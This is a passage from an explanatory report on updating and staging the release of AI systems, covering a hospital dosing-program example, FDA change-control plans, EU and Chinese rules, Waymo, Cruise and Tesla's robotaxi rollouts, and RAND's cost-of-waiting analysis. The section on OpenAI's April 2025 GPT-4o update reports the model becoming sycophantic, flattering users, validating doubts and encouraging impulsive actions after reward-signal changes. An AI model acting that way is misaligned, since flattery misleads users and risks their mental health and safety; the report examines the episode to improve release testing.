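The inequality for version 2 assumed that staff respond to the same dose in the same way after an update. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) casts doubt on this assumption. People who work with a model learn when to trust it, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. The paper showed that a more accurate model can therefore lead to worse decisions by the person and the model together.

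Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients have failing kidneys, and version 1 of the dosing program gets the dose wrong for all of them and right for the other 900. The pharmacists have learned this, so they work out the kidney patients' doses themselves, with 5 mistakes, and accept the program's doses for everyone else. Version 2 makes only 50 errors per 1,000 patients, but 45 of them are among the patients whose doses the pharmacists have learned to accept.

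| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Program errors per 1,000 patients | 100 | 50 |
| Errors among patients with healthy kidneys | 0 | 45 |
| Pharmacists' own errors with kidney patients | 5 | 5 |
| Errors that reach patients | 5 | 50 |

The updated program makes half as many errors, but ten times as many errors reach patients. The update would have passed both an accuracy test and a comparison with every earlier version.

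Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. In this example it is 855 out of 900, or 95%. On three high-stakes prediction tasks, they found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates. They propose penalizing the new version during training for errors the old version did not make, which usually lowers accuracy slightly.

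A hospital can also count new errors separately from old ones and show pharmacists examples before the switch. It should then repeat its planted-error test, because the catch rate it measured with version 1 may no longer hold. The hospital has to repeat these steps for every substantial update, and frequent releases give pharmacists little time to learn any version's weaknesses.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

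After good test results, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, but had to withdraw it within days. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this raised safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

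The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward the model for good answers during training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

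Before the release, OpenAI's tests on prepared questions generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its guidelines discouraged sycophancy, but none of its release tests measured it.

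OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the update had a problem, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

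In its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. This criticism applies to the testing as well as the training, since both depended partly on whether users liked the model's answers. Although the test cases were new, the measure was not independent of the training, so a model that had learned to please people was bound to do well.

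None of the approval policies would have caught this fault either, unless somebody had chosen sycophancy as one of the measures. OpenAI has since added tests for it and changed several other conditions for release:

- Problems with behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, can now block a release, even if the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who have agreed to give feedback.
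- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first change is the most useful, because it gives weight to the concerns of the only people who noticed anything wrong before the release. But OpenAI published no threshold for how much unease should stop an update, and it still makes that decision itself, under the same pressure to release. The rapid rollback limited exposure to a few days because the fault was frequent and obvious in conversation. A model that gave slightly worse advice to a few suicidal users might have stayed in use for months.

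### Changes that regulators authorise in advance

OpenAI could release and withdraw its update without anyone's approval, but makers of medical devices need a regulator's approval and face what ethicists call the update problem. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* explains that approving only a fixed version gives up much of the benefit of learning from new data, while approving a changing system may expose patients to risks that appear after approval.

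In the US, a device maker can use a predetermined change control plan, which states in advance which changes it may make and how it will test each one. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise these plans. If a change follows the authorised plan, the maker does not need to submit a new application for it.

The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends a plan with three parts. The table applies them to an example from the December 2024 edition, a model that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable.

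| Part | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A short list of specific changes | Retrain on more data to reduce false alarms |
| Modification protocol | Methods for handling data, retraining, testing and releasing updates, with pass marks | False alarms must fall significantly, and sensitivity must stay within a set margin of the original model's |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together | Whether fewer false alarms justify a small loss of sensitivity |

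The December 2024 edition also asks how a maker that reuses test data will avoid adapting the model to it, and whether the maker has a rollback procedure. If an update fails its test, the maker must record the failure and not release the update. But the maker may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. That exception is reasonable after a power cut, but a maker that used it freely could get a harmful update through by luck. An update with a 5% chance of passing each test has an almost 10% chance of passing at least one of two.

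To guard against gradual decline, the FDA wants makers to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest modified one. This stops a model from falling far below the original, but the model can still lose its later gains. Suppose a model starts at 85% sensitivity and one update takes it to 95%. Ten more updates could each lose a point and pass both comparisons, because each is close to the last and none is worse than the original. If the original met the safety criterion, the model would still meet it after this decline, but patients would lose the improvement. aACP-BAC would prevent the decline by also comparing each update with the 95% version.

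A similar rule applies when a new device is compared with an existing one. Manufacturers bring many devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change plan, the new device must be substantially equivalent to the version the FDA authorised, without any changes made under the plan. A modified version can be used for the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

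#### How much agility does a US plan allow?

A maker with an authorised plan can retrain as often as its data allow. The FDA will consider plans in which software installs updates automatically, or in which each hospital's version adapts to local patients. But changes must stay within the device's intended use, and generally within the same patients and conditions.

The FDA's hypothetical examples show which changes a maker can make under its plan and which need a new application. A maker of software that analyses skin lesions could add two new smartphones whose cameras met the specifications in its plan, but it would need a new application to use a heat-sensing camera or to offer the software directly to patients. A maker of ventilator software planned to retrain its model for a particular group of patients. It needed a new application because it had to change its method of deciding which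 answers were right, even though the plan covered the retraining.

Agile teams could therefore improve a model's performance in short cycles, but they could not follow the Agile Manifesto's advice to welcome new requirements late in a project. A device maker that learned something unexpected from its users would usually have to go back to the FDA. This limit is sensible because a new use needs its own evidence.

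Brown and Szewczyk (2025) write in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the August 2025 edition covers all three main routes to the US market, so makers of most kinds of AI device can use these plans. In December 2024 the FDA reported strong interest in them and said that most of the plans it had reviewed were for machine learning. It gave no count, so we can't tell from its statement how many makers have a plan or have released an update under one.

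#### China and the European Union

China is stricter. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, its medical regulator does not let a device keep learning while in use. A change to the algorithm normally needs a new review. Retraining on new data needs one if performance differs from the registered version by a statistically significant amount, even if the model has improved. A small test can fail to detect a large change, so under this rule a maker that tests on fewer patients is less likely to need a review.

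Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. A change is a substantial modification if the maker did not plan it in the original assessment and it affects whether the system still meets those requirements, or if it alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the maker determined in advance and documented in the original assessment do not count.

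The EU approach resembles the American plan on paper, but differs mainly in who checks the planned changes. For most stand-alone high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, the maker carries out the conformity assessment itself, so it can write and approve its own list of permitted changes. This allows more agility than the FDA does, but the safety criterion holds only if the maker enforces it on itself. For AI in products that already need an outside assessor under EU safety law, the assessor can examine the planned changes as well.

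A hospital that buys a high-risk system and substantially modifies it takes on the maker's legal duties. Retraining a model on local patients' data could count as a substantial modification if the maker had not planned for it. The hospital would then need the test data and expertise to assess the new version, which few hospitals have.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. Most systems already on the market by then will come under them only if their design changes significantly. A maker could therefore avoid the duties by leaving an old model alone, even when an update would make it safer.

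## What does the staged release of self-driving cars show?

In the US, a maker of self-driving cars can usually update its whole fleet without asking a regulator first. Waymo, Cruise and Tesla all released their cars on public roads in stages, with very different results. There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile on city streets than human drivers are. But they have not matched this record on freeways (motorways), where California banned Waymo's driverless cars in November 2026 because they kept driving into roadworks.

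### Waymo's stages

Waymo began in 2009 as a project at Google, with trained employees behind the wheel. Since then it has mostly relaxed one limit at a time, usually letting employees ride in a new setting before members of the public.

| Date | New stage |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Selected members of the public ride near Phoenix with a trained driver on board |
| 2020 | Driverless service opens to the public in Phoenix |
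| 2022 to 2024 | San Francisco, then Los Angeles, then limited service in Austin |
| 2024 | Employees ride on freeways without a driver |
| November 2025 | Selected public riders use freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix |
| November 2026 | Service in 15 metropolitan areas, with freeway rides in five until Waymo suspends them |

According to its safety page, Waymo requires each new combination of software and hardware to meet acceptance criteria for the vehicle, its driving and the operation of the fleet before release. The company then sets out the evidence in a safety case meant to show an "absence of unreasonable risk". Some tests compare the car with an imagined driver who is sober and always watching the hazard, a stricter standard than the average driver. These conditions are sensible, but Waymo writes them and decides whether a version has met them.

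California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adds its own conditions, requiring separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and carrying the public. The permits can cover very large areas. In November 2025, the DMV opened the entire Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California to Waymo at the same time, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

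### Cruise and the missing part of the video

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, also started small. In June 2022 California let it charge for driverless rides in parts of San Francisco, with 30 cars, only at night and at no more than 30 mph. On 10 August 2023 the state let both Cruise and Waymo charge for rides across the city at any hour, although city officials complained that stalled cars were blocking fire engines. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

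On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is sensible after most minor crashes, but the software had not recognised that she was under the car.

The DMV said that Cruise first showed it a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing danger to the public and misrepresentation by the company. Lawyers hired to investigate concluded that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection but had not mentioned the dragging. They found no plan to deceive, and blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators. In November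 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the next month.

### Tesla's customers as test drivers

Waymo and Cruise paid people to supervise their early cars, while Tesla sold its software to customers and had them supervise it. In October 2020, Tesla gave a few customers a test version of "Full Self-Driving", which required the driver to watch the road at all times. From 2021 it chose further testers partly by a score for how safely they drove, and by the end of 2022 any buyer in North America could have the software. The score measured customers' driving, such as how gently they braked, and not whether the software was ready for more customers.

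This arrangement depends on constant human attention, which lapsed in the Tempe crash, and customers have no employer checking on them. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that the software had run red lights and driven into opposing lanes.

Tesla says its supervised software has far fewer major collisions than human drivers. Motorhead, a pseudonymous blogger, disputes this in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026). Motorhead counted 950 crashes with airbag deployments among Teslas using driver assistance from January to September 2026, and said the number of such crashes had grown faster than the miles driven. The count alone is weak evidence about safety, because more cars now use the software and more of their driving is in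 cities.

#### The robotaxis

Tesla's taxi service started in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. Jacobs reported nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles by November, compared with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers (*Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*). The comparison is unfair to Tesla because companies must report minor contacts that most people would never report to the police. In a study of several companies' earlier crash reports, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety judged only 22% of the crashes serious enough for a person to report (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Applying that share to Tesla leaves about two crashes. Human drivers would have two or more in 500,000 miles about a quarter of the time, so the figures cannot show that Tesla's cars were worse.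 They are also poor evidence that the cars could drive alone, since the employees may have prevented other crashes.

In early 2026 Tesla began offering some rides in Austin with no employee in the car, though BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* described unconfirmed reports of a second car following behind. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reported that by July the company claimed 380,000 miles without a monitor and "zero notable incidents". Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, a human would have a 29% chance of driving 380,000 miles without an injury crash. Tesla said in September that it had passed one million miles. A million miles with no injuries would be much better evidence, but a claim of no "notable" incidents could leave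 some injuries out.

Remote help doesn't always make the cars safer. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxi* describes two crashes in which remote employees were driving. One drove a car up a kerb into a metal fence, and the other hit a barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph.

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service with the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, NHTSA, 2026). Tesla says the car complies and needs no exemption. The design makes it harder to return to an earlier stage of release with an employee on board, because the employee would have no ordinary brake pedal to press.

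### How do Waymo's crashes compare with human drivers'?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas without a human driver. It publishes its crash rates alongside estimates for human drivers on the same kinds of road. The intervals in this table are calculated from Waymo's figures using the standard Poisson method, treating the human rate as exactly known.

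| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance, but the intervals do not account for errors in the comparison itself. Waymo raises the human injury figure because about 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo also does not count a crash as serious until it obtains the police report. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction in serious crashes would fall from 95% to 90%.

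The company did this analysis itself, although its methods have passed peer review and its crash reports are public. The IIHS study is more independent, though it relied on mileage supplied by Waymo. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and trivial contacts, then compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to 2024 with human driving in the same places. They found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes. The 68% figure is based on 64 Waymo crashes and has an interval of roughly 59–75%. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

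Some critics say that comparing Waymo's cars with all human drivers mainly shows the value of new cars with automatic braking (*Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes*, Infobae, 2026). The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested this objection in a study of insurance claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars (*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, 2026). New safety equipment therefore explains little of the difference.

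Figures for individual cities can still mislead. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where it has driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would average about two such crashes over that distance, with a 15% chance of having none. The combined figure for all the cities is much more reliable.

### Can the mileage settle deaths?

Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to show whether their death rate is lower than that of human drivers, as the company acknowledges. The US road death rate has been around 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At that rate, human drivers would be involved in three or four deaths in 271 million miles.

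Waymo has almost reached Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumed no deaths. *Data*, an Arizona newspaper article, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist rear-ended a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. In January 2025, a speeding car hit stopped traffic in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone. Waymo's driving does not seem to have caused either death, but the human figures include deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include these two.

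With two deaths in 271 million miles, the 95% upper limit is 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate. If nobody else died in a crash involving a Waymo, the company would need a total of about 570 million miles to bring the limit down to the human rate of about 1.1. At its recent pace of about 4 million miles a week, it would reach that total around the end of 2027. Even then the comparison would be rough, because the national rate includes freeways and country roads.

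Waymo also cites its simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all the crashes in which it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% of those in which it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about crashes that people cause, but such a test would not have revealed Cruise's mistake, because a human driver would be unlikely to make it.

### The freeway fault that came back

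Waymo's freeway release looked careful, with employees riding first and a growing share of the public getting access after them. The company also knew what might go wrong. Baron reported from the launch, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, that a Waymo engineering director had named higher speeds, construction and police activity as things that make freeways different.

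On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area. Waymo paused freeway rides and recalled its whole fleet in June. According to the recall filing, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the software either failed to recognise the roadworks or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The cars began returning to freeways in late July, after a software update.

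The update did not work well enough. Eight more incidents occurred in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 6 November another car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. The DMV banned driverless Waymos from California's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

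Waymo replied that the construction-zone encounters had involved no injuries or collisions and called them "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). The lack of injuries and collisions is true but not very reassuring, because a car travelling at speed past road workers is a serious near miss. It is also hard to accept that the incidents were largely isolated after a recall, a repair and 11 further incidents.

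The DMV will lift the ban when Waymo demonstrates that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. This condition would be much stronger if it included a number. If the cars handled 300 closures without a failure, with trained drivers ready to take over, the 3/n rule would support the claim that they fail at no more than one closure in 100. The closures would have to be at different sites to count as separate tests. Ordinary freeway miles would be a poor substitute because most contain no roadworks.

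### One update, thousands of cars

A recall of self-driving software rarely means that anyone takes a car to a garage. The company files a notice and sends out new code. Waymo's recalls since the start of 2025 have grown with its fleet:

| Recall | Vehicles | Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,212 | Minor crashes with obstacles in the road | Software update |
| December 2025 | About 3,000 | Passing stopped school buses | Software update |
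| April 2026 | 3,791 | Driving into floodwater on faster roads | Interim update and weather limits |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway roadworks | Freeway pause, then an update |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes | Freeway driving removed; no full fix yet |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Not staying stopped for police hand signals | Software update before the recall |

Waymo's flood recall shows how quickly an update can reach a fleet. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. The company sent an interim update to every affected car by the end of that day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. No company could retrain thousands of human drivers in a day. But the update did not fully fix the problem. In May Waymo had to pause service in parts of Texas and Georgia because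 its cars were still entering flooded streets, as CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

Releasing software quickly can also spread a fault. In October 2021 Tesla sent customers a new test version of its driving software that could make cars brake suddenly for hazards that weren't there. Tesla withdrew the version within about a day and later recalled 11,704 cars. A slower release that started with a few hundred cars would probably have exposed such a frequent fault before most customers received the software.

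Cars that share software also make the same mistakes at the same time. Seven Waymos misread a row of cones on the same day, a mistake a human driver usually makes alone. NHTSA's documents for the flood recall list the estimated share of vehicles with the defect as 100%. Adding cars to the fleet therefore doesn't reduce the share with such a fault, and a rare situation, such as a storm over a whole city, could trigger it in hundreds of cars at once.

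### Did Waymo expand faster than its evidence?

On the streets it already served, Waymo's pace looks reasonable. Its weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, so they doubled about every five months. That is slower than in Bishop and colleagues' example of a test car, where the fleet could triple every month. Waymo added about 29% to its total driverless mileage in the first quarter of 2026 and about 23% in the second. Both increases are within a confidence horizon of half the past use, and a horizon of that length requires a prior belief of only 72% for 95% confidence.

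That calculation covers only the kinds of accident that have not happened yet, such as a death caused by the car's own driving. Injury crashes are common enough to measure directly, and the fleet's growth does not seem to have made the cars less safe by that measure. Waymo's researchers estimated an 80% reduction in injury crashes after 7.1 million miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), and the reduction was 82% after 271 million. In Los Angeles, the number of accidents tripled in 2025 as Waymo added cars, but the Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026).

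The case for expansion is weaker in new places. Waymo served five metropolitan areas in November 2025 and 15 a year later, but its comparison covers only five, none of which gets much snow. The comparison also excludes freeways because, Waymo says, it has driven too few miles on them. Waymo opened freeways in three metropolitan areas in November 2025 and later extended the service to Miami and Austin. The confidence horizon for freeways had to start again that November, however many miles Waymo had driven on city streets. With a longer trial in one area, fewer cars would have had the roadworks fault, though Waymo might not have found it any sooner.

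The return in July is harder to defend. The company had just found that its cars drove into closed lanes, so its earlier confidence was no longer justified. It needed evidence specifically about closures, and the failures that began by October suggest it had too little.

Tesla expanded its self-driving taxi service much more slowly than it had promised. Elon Musk said in 2025 that the taxis would reach half the US population by about the end of that year. In September 2026, they were running only in parts of Texas and Florida. Whatever the reason for the slower pace, it limited the harm that any fault could do.

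### How much of the difference comes from staging?

The three companies differed in more than how they staged their releases. Tesla relies mainly on cameras, while Waymo and Cruise added radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Tesla's customers drove everywhere from city streets to country roads, while Waymo chose the areas where its cars operated. A better safety record for Waymo could therefore come from its sensors, maps or choice of roads as well as from its staged release.

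Cruise and Waymo are easier to compare because they operated in the same city and received the same permission on the same day. Ten weeks later, Cruise lost its permits, while Waymo kept its own. Cruise had expanded quickly, but slower growth might not have revealed the fault that made its car drag a pedestrian, which appeared only after a rare sequence of events. The DMV objected to the danger of that fault and to the way Cruise described it. Staged release relies on honest reports, because a regulator that is told only part of what happened in a collision cannot judge whether the next stage is safe.

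The clearest benefit of staging is that Waymo could withdraw from freeways and keep serving city streets. A company that had released one product for all roads would have had to stop all service or keep running cars with the fault. Waymo's freeway record also shows a weakness in its stages, which allowed it to restore a function before outsiders knew whether the repair worked.

Outsiders cannot check most of this for the other companies. IIHS found 50 police-reportable Cruise crashes and 10 from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, but could not calculate crash rates because neither company had published its driverless mileage. Tesla asked NHTSA to redact parts of its crash reports until 2026. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that company dashboards like Waymo's can serve as publicity and play down unusual failures. Waymo answers that anyone can download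 its data and repeat the analysis. That is a good answer for crashes, but the crash rate doesn't include incidents such as a car entering a closed lane without hitting anything. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, so a regulator could not use the reports it now receives to enforce a maximum crash rate for the next stage.

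## Who bears the risk of an early release, and what does waiting cost?

A maximum crash rate would keep dangerous self-driving cars off the road, but if it were too strict, it would also keep off cars that are safer than human drivers. A hospital's safety limit can have the same effect. Suppose doctors who set blood-thinner doses by hand cause serious bleeding in one patient in 10,000, and a dosing program would cause it in one in 50,000. The program fails the hospital's limit of one in 100,000. But for every 100,000 patients treated while the hospital waits for a better version, dosing by hand causes ten serious bleeds, where the program would have caused two.

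Waiting can therefore injure people too, though nobody will record those eight patients as victims of a delay. But the people who bear the risk of an early release are often not the ones who benefit from it, and the rules that protect them work much better for users than for bystanders.

### The cost of waiting for nearly perfect cars

RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, estimated how waiting for safer self-driving cars would affect road deaths. It compared a policy that allows sales once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. The model calculates road deaths year by year, with and without self-driving cars. Its inputs include how quickly traffic grows, how quickly people adopt the cars, how quickly the cars improve and whether owners can upgrade old ones.

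Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios. The 10% policy saved more lives in the short term in most of them, and in the long term in all of them. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives this pair as an example:

| | Release when 10% safer | Wait until 90% safer |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are about 90% safer than human drivers | By 2035 | At release |
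| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths here, even though buyers adopt the safer cars more quickly. The agreement among the 500 scenarios is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they all come from one model. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model does not predict how fast the cars will spread or improve, and that users supply those assumptions. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was president of a company developing self-driving vehicles, and says that he had no influence on the report.

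#### Does improvement need a wide release?

A simple formula shows where the benefit comes from:

lives saved per year = road deaths without the cars × share of miles they drive × reduction in the death rate

*Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, reports that road crashes killed 39,345 people in the US in 2024. At that level, automated cars that were 10% safer than human drivers and drove 1% of all miles would save about 39 lives a year. If they drove 80% of all miles, they would save about 3,100 lives, or about 28,000 if they were also 90% safer. The case for early release therefore depends mostly on how much safer and more widely used the cars later become, because they would save few lives at first.

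Kalra and Groves expect self-driving cars to improve faster after a wide release because the cars learn from the miles they drive. They agree that waiting would do little harm if the cars could improve quickly without a wide release, but they consider this implausible. Waymo's record makes it look much more plausible. Its reduction in injury crashes was already about 80% after 7.1 million driverless miles, which is about two miles for every million that Americans drive in a year.

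Waymo's figure covers injuries rather than deaths, and the company had spent years on public roads with trained drivers. But a long, limited release produced most of the improvement that RAND expected would require mass use. If a regulator requires such a release, the number of lives lost by waiting may be much lower than 520,000.

The 10% rule would also be almost impossible to apply. Confirming a death rate 10% lower than that of human drivers would take tens of billions of miles of driving by Kalra and Paddock's method. A regulator who relied on estimates instead would sometimes approve cars that were worse than human drivers. Kalra said in 2017 that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety.

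#### What if a crash turns the public against the cars?

Kalra also warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry. In the example above, suppose a backlash after early release would keep self-driving cars off the roads until after 2070, and that waiting until 2040 would remove this danger completely. Early release would still save more lives on average unless the chance of a backlash were above 47%. By this rough estimate, fear of public anger is a poor reason to wait 20 years.

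The risk of that backlash is a better reason for a short delay. Moving the whole early-release scenario back by two years would mean about 57,000 more deaths by 2070 at the 2024 level of road deaths, which is about 5% of the 1.1 million. The delay would be worth it if it reduced the chance of the backlash by more than about five percentage points. Cruise's experience suggests that the public, or at least the regulator, can distinguish between companies. California suspended Cruise's permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, but let Waymo continue operating in the same city.

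RAND's report suggests that "a middle ground" may save the most lives, and it doesn't recommend releasing the cars at the first sign of an advantage. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes the "middle ground" passage.

### Who runs the risk?

Total deaths can fall while the risk to some people rises. Suppose that human drivers in a city kill 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and that self-driving cars would kill 62 occupants and 28 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 10%, so the cars would pass RAND's lower threshold, but pedestrian deaths would rise by 40%.

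Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that the public is unlikely to accept this kind of risk transfer, especially onto children, road workers or disabled people. They regard lower total risk as necessary but not sufficient. They also describe a transfer over time, in which today's road users face extra danger so that tomorrow's will be safer. Kalra and Groves avoid the most extreme version of this transfer because their cars are already slightly safer than human drivers when they go on sale. But if enough lives are at stake later, the same argument from future benefits could justify releasing cars that are worse than human drivers.

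The buyer may also lose out. Koopman and Widen imagine a new car that is 10% safer than the average car only because it has automatic emergency braking. Its self-driving software makes it more dangerous than the same car driven by a person. The buyer would be safest with the braking on and the software off, but the software would count as an improvement in a comparison with all human drivers.

Airbags are a good precedent for releasing an imperfect safety device. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that airbags had killed 320 people in the US by 2009, while frontal airbags saved 50,457 between 1975 and 2017. Early designs were dangerous for people sitting out of position, and makers improved them after release. Airbags saved far more people than they killed, but those who died did not benefit from that, and a particular passenger could not have used the total to decide whether to sit in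 front of an early design.

It also matters whether people can decline the risk. A patient in the Utah pilot can ask for a physician, but Elaine Herzberg could not opt out of Uber's test in Tempe.

### Van de Poel's conditions for a responsible experiment

*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) argues that a company releasing a technology with little operating experience behind it is conducting an experiment on society. Medical researchers normally ask each subject for informed consent, but van de Poel gives three reasons why this is not enough for technology. A company may be unable to identify everyone it will affect. If it could, a single refusal would block something that benefited millions. And when the risks are unknown, nobody has the information people would need to consent.

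He therefore goes back to the ethical principles behind the rules for medical experiments and derives 16 conditions from them:

| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 1. Use other reasonable ways of learning first<br>2. Monitor risks while protecting privacy<br>3. Be able and willing to change or stop the experiment<br>4. Contain risks as far as reasonably possible<br>5. Scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and learn more<br>6. Keep the set-up flexible and avoid becoming locked in to the technology<br>7. Do not undermine society's resilience |
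| Doing good | 8. Have reason to expect social benefits<br>9. Make clear who is responsible for what |
| Respecting autonomy | 10. Inform the people exposed<br>11. Get approval from a democratically legitimate body<br>12. Give the people exposed influence over the experiment<br>13. Let them withdraw |
| Justice | 14. Leave vulnerable people out, protect them further or make sure they particularly benefit<br>15. Distribute risks and benefits fairly<br>16. Make harm reversible or, failing that, compensate for it |

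In this scheme, approval by a democratic body replaces individual consent. Van de Poel recognises that a majority could then sacrifice a few people for everyone else's benefit, and he includes the conditions that follow to prevent this. He intends each condition as a duty that a stronger moral reason can override, not as an item on a checklist.

The conditions contain no numbers, so they cannot replace a fixed safety criterion. A company could inform everyone, expand slowly and pay compensation while running a system that injured far too many people. The eighth condition is also lenient, requiring only a reasonable expectation of benefit, because nobody can calculate the balance of benefit and harm for a truly new technology. Once a company has millions of miles of data, a regulator can ask for stronger evidence of benefit.

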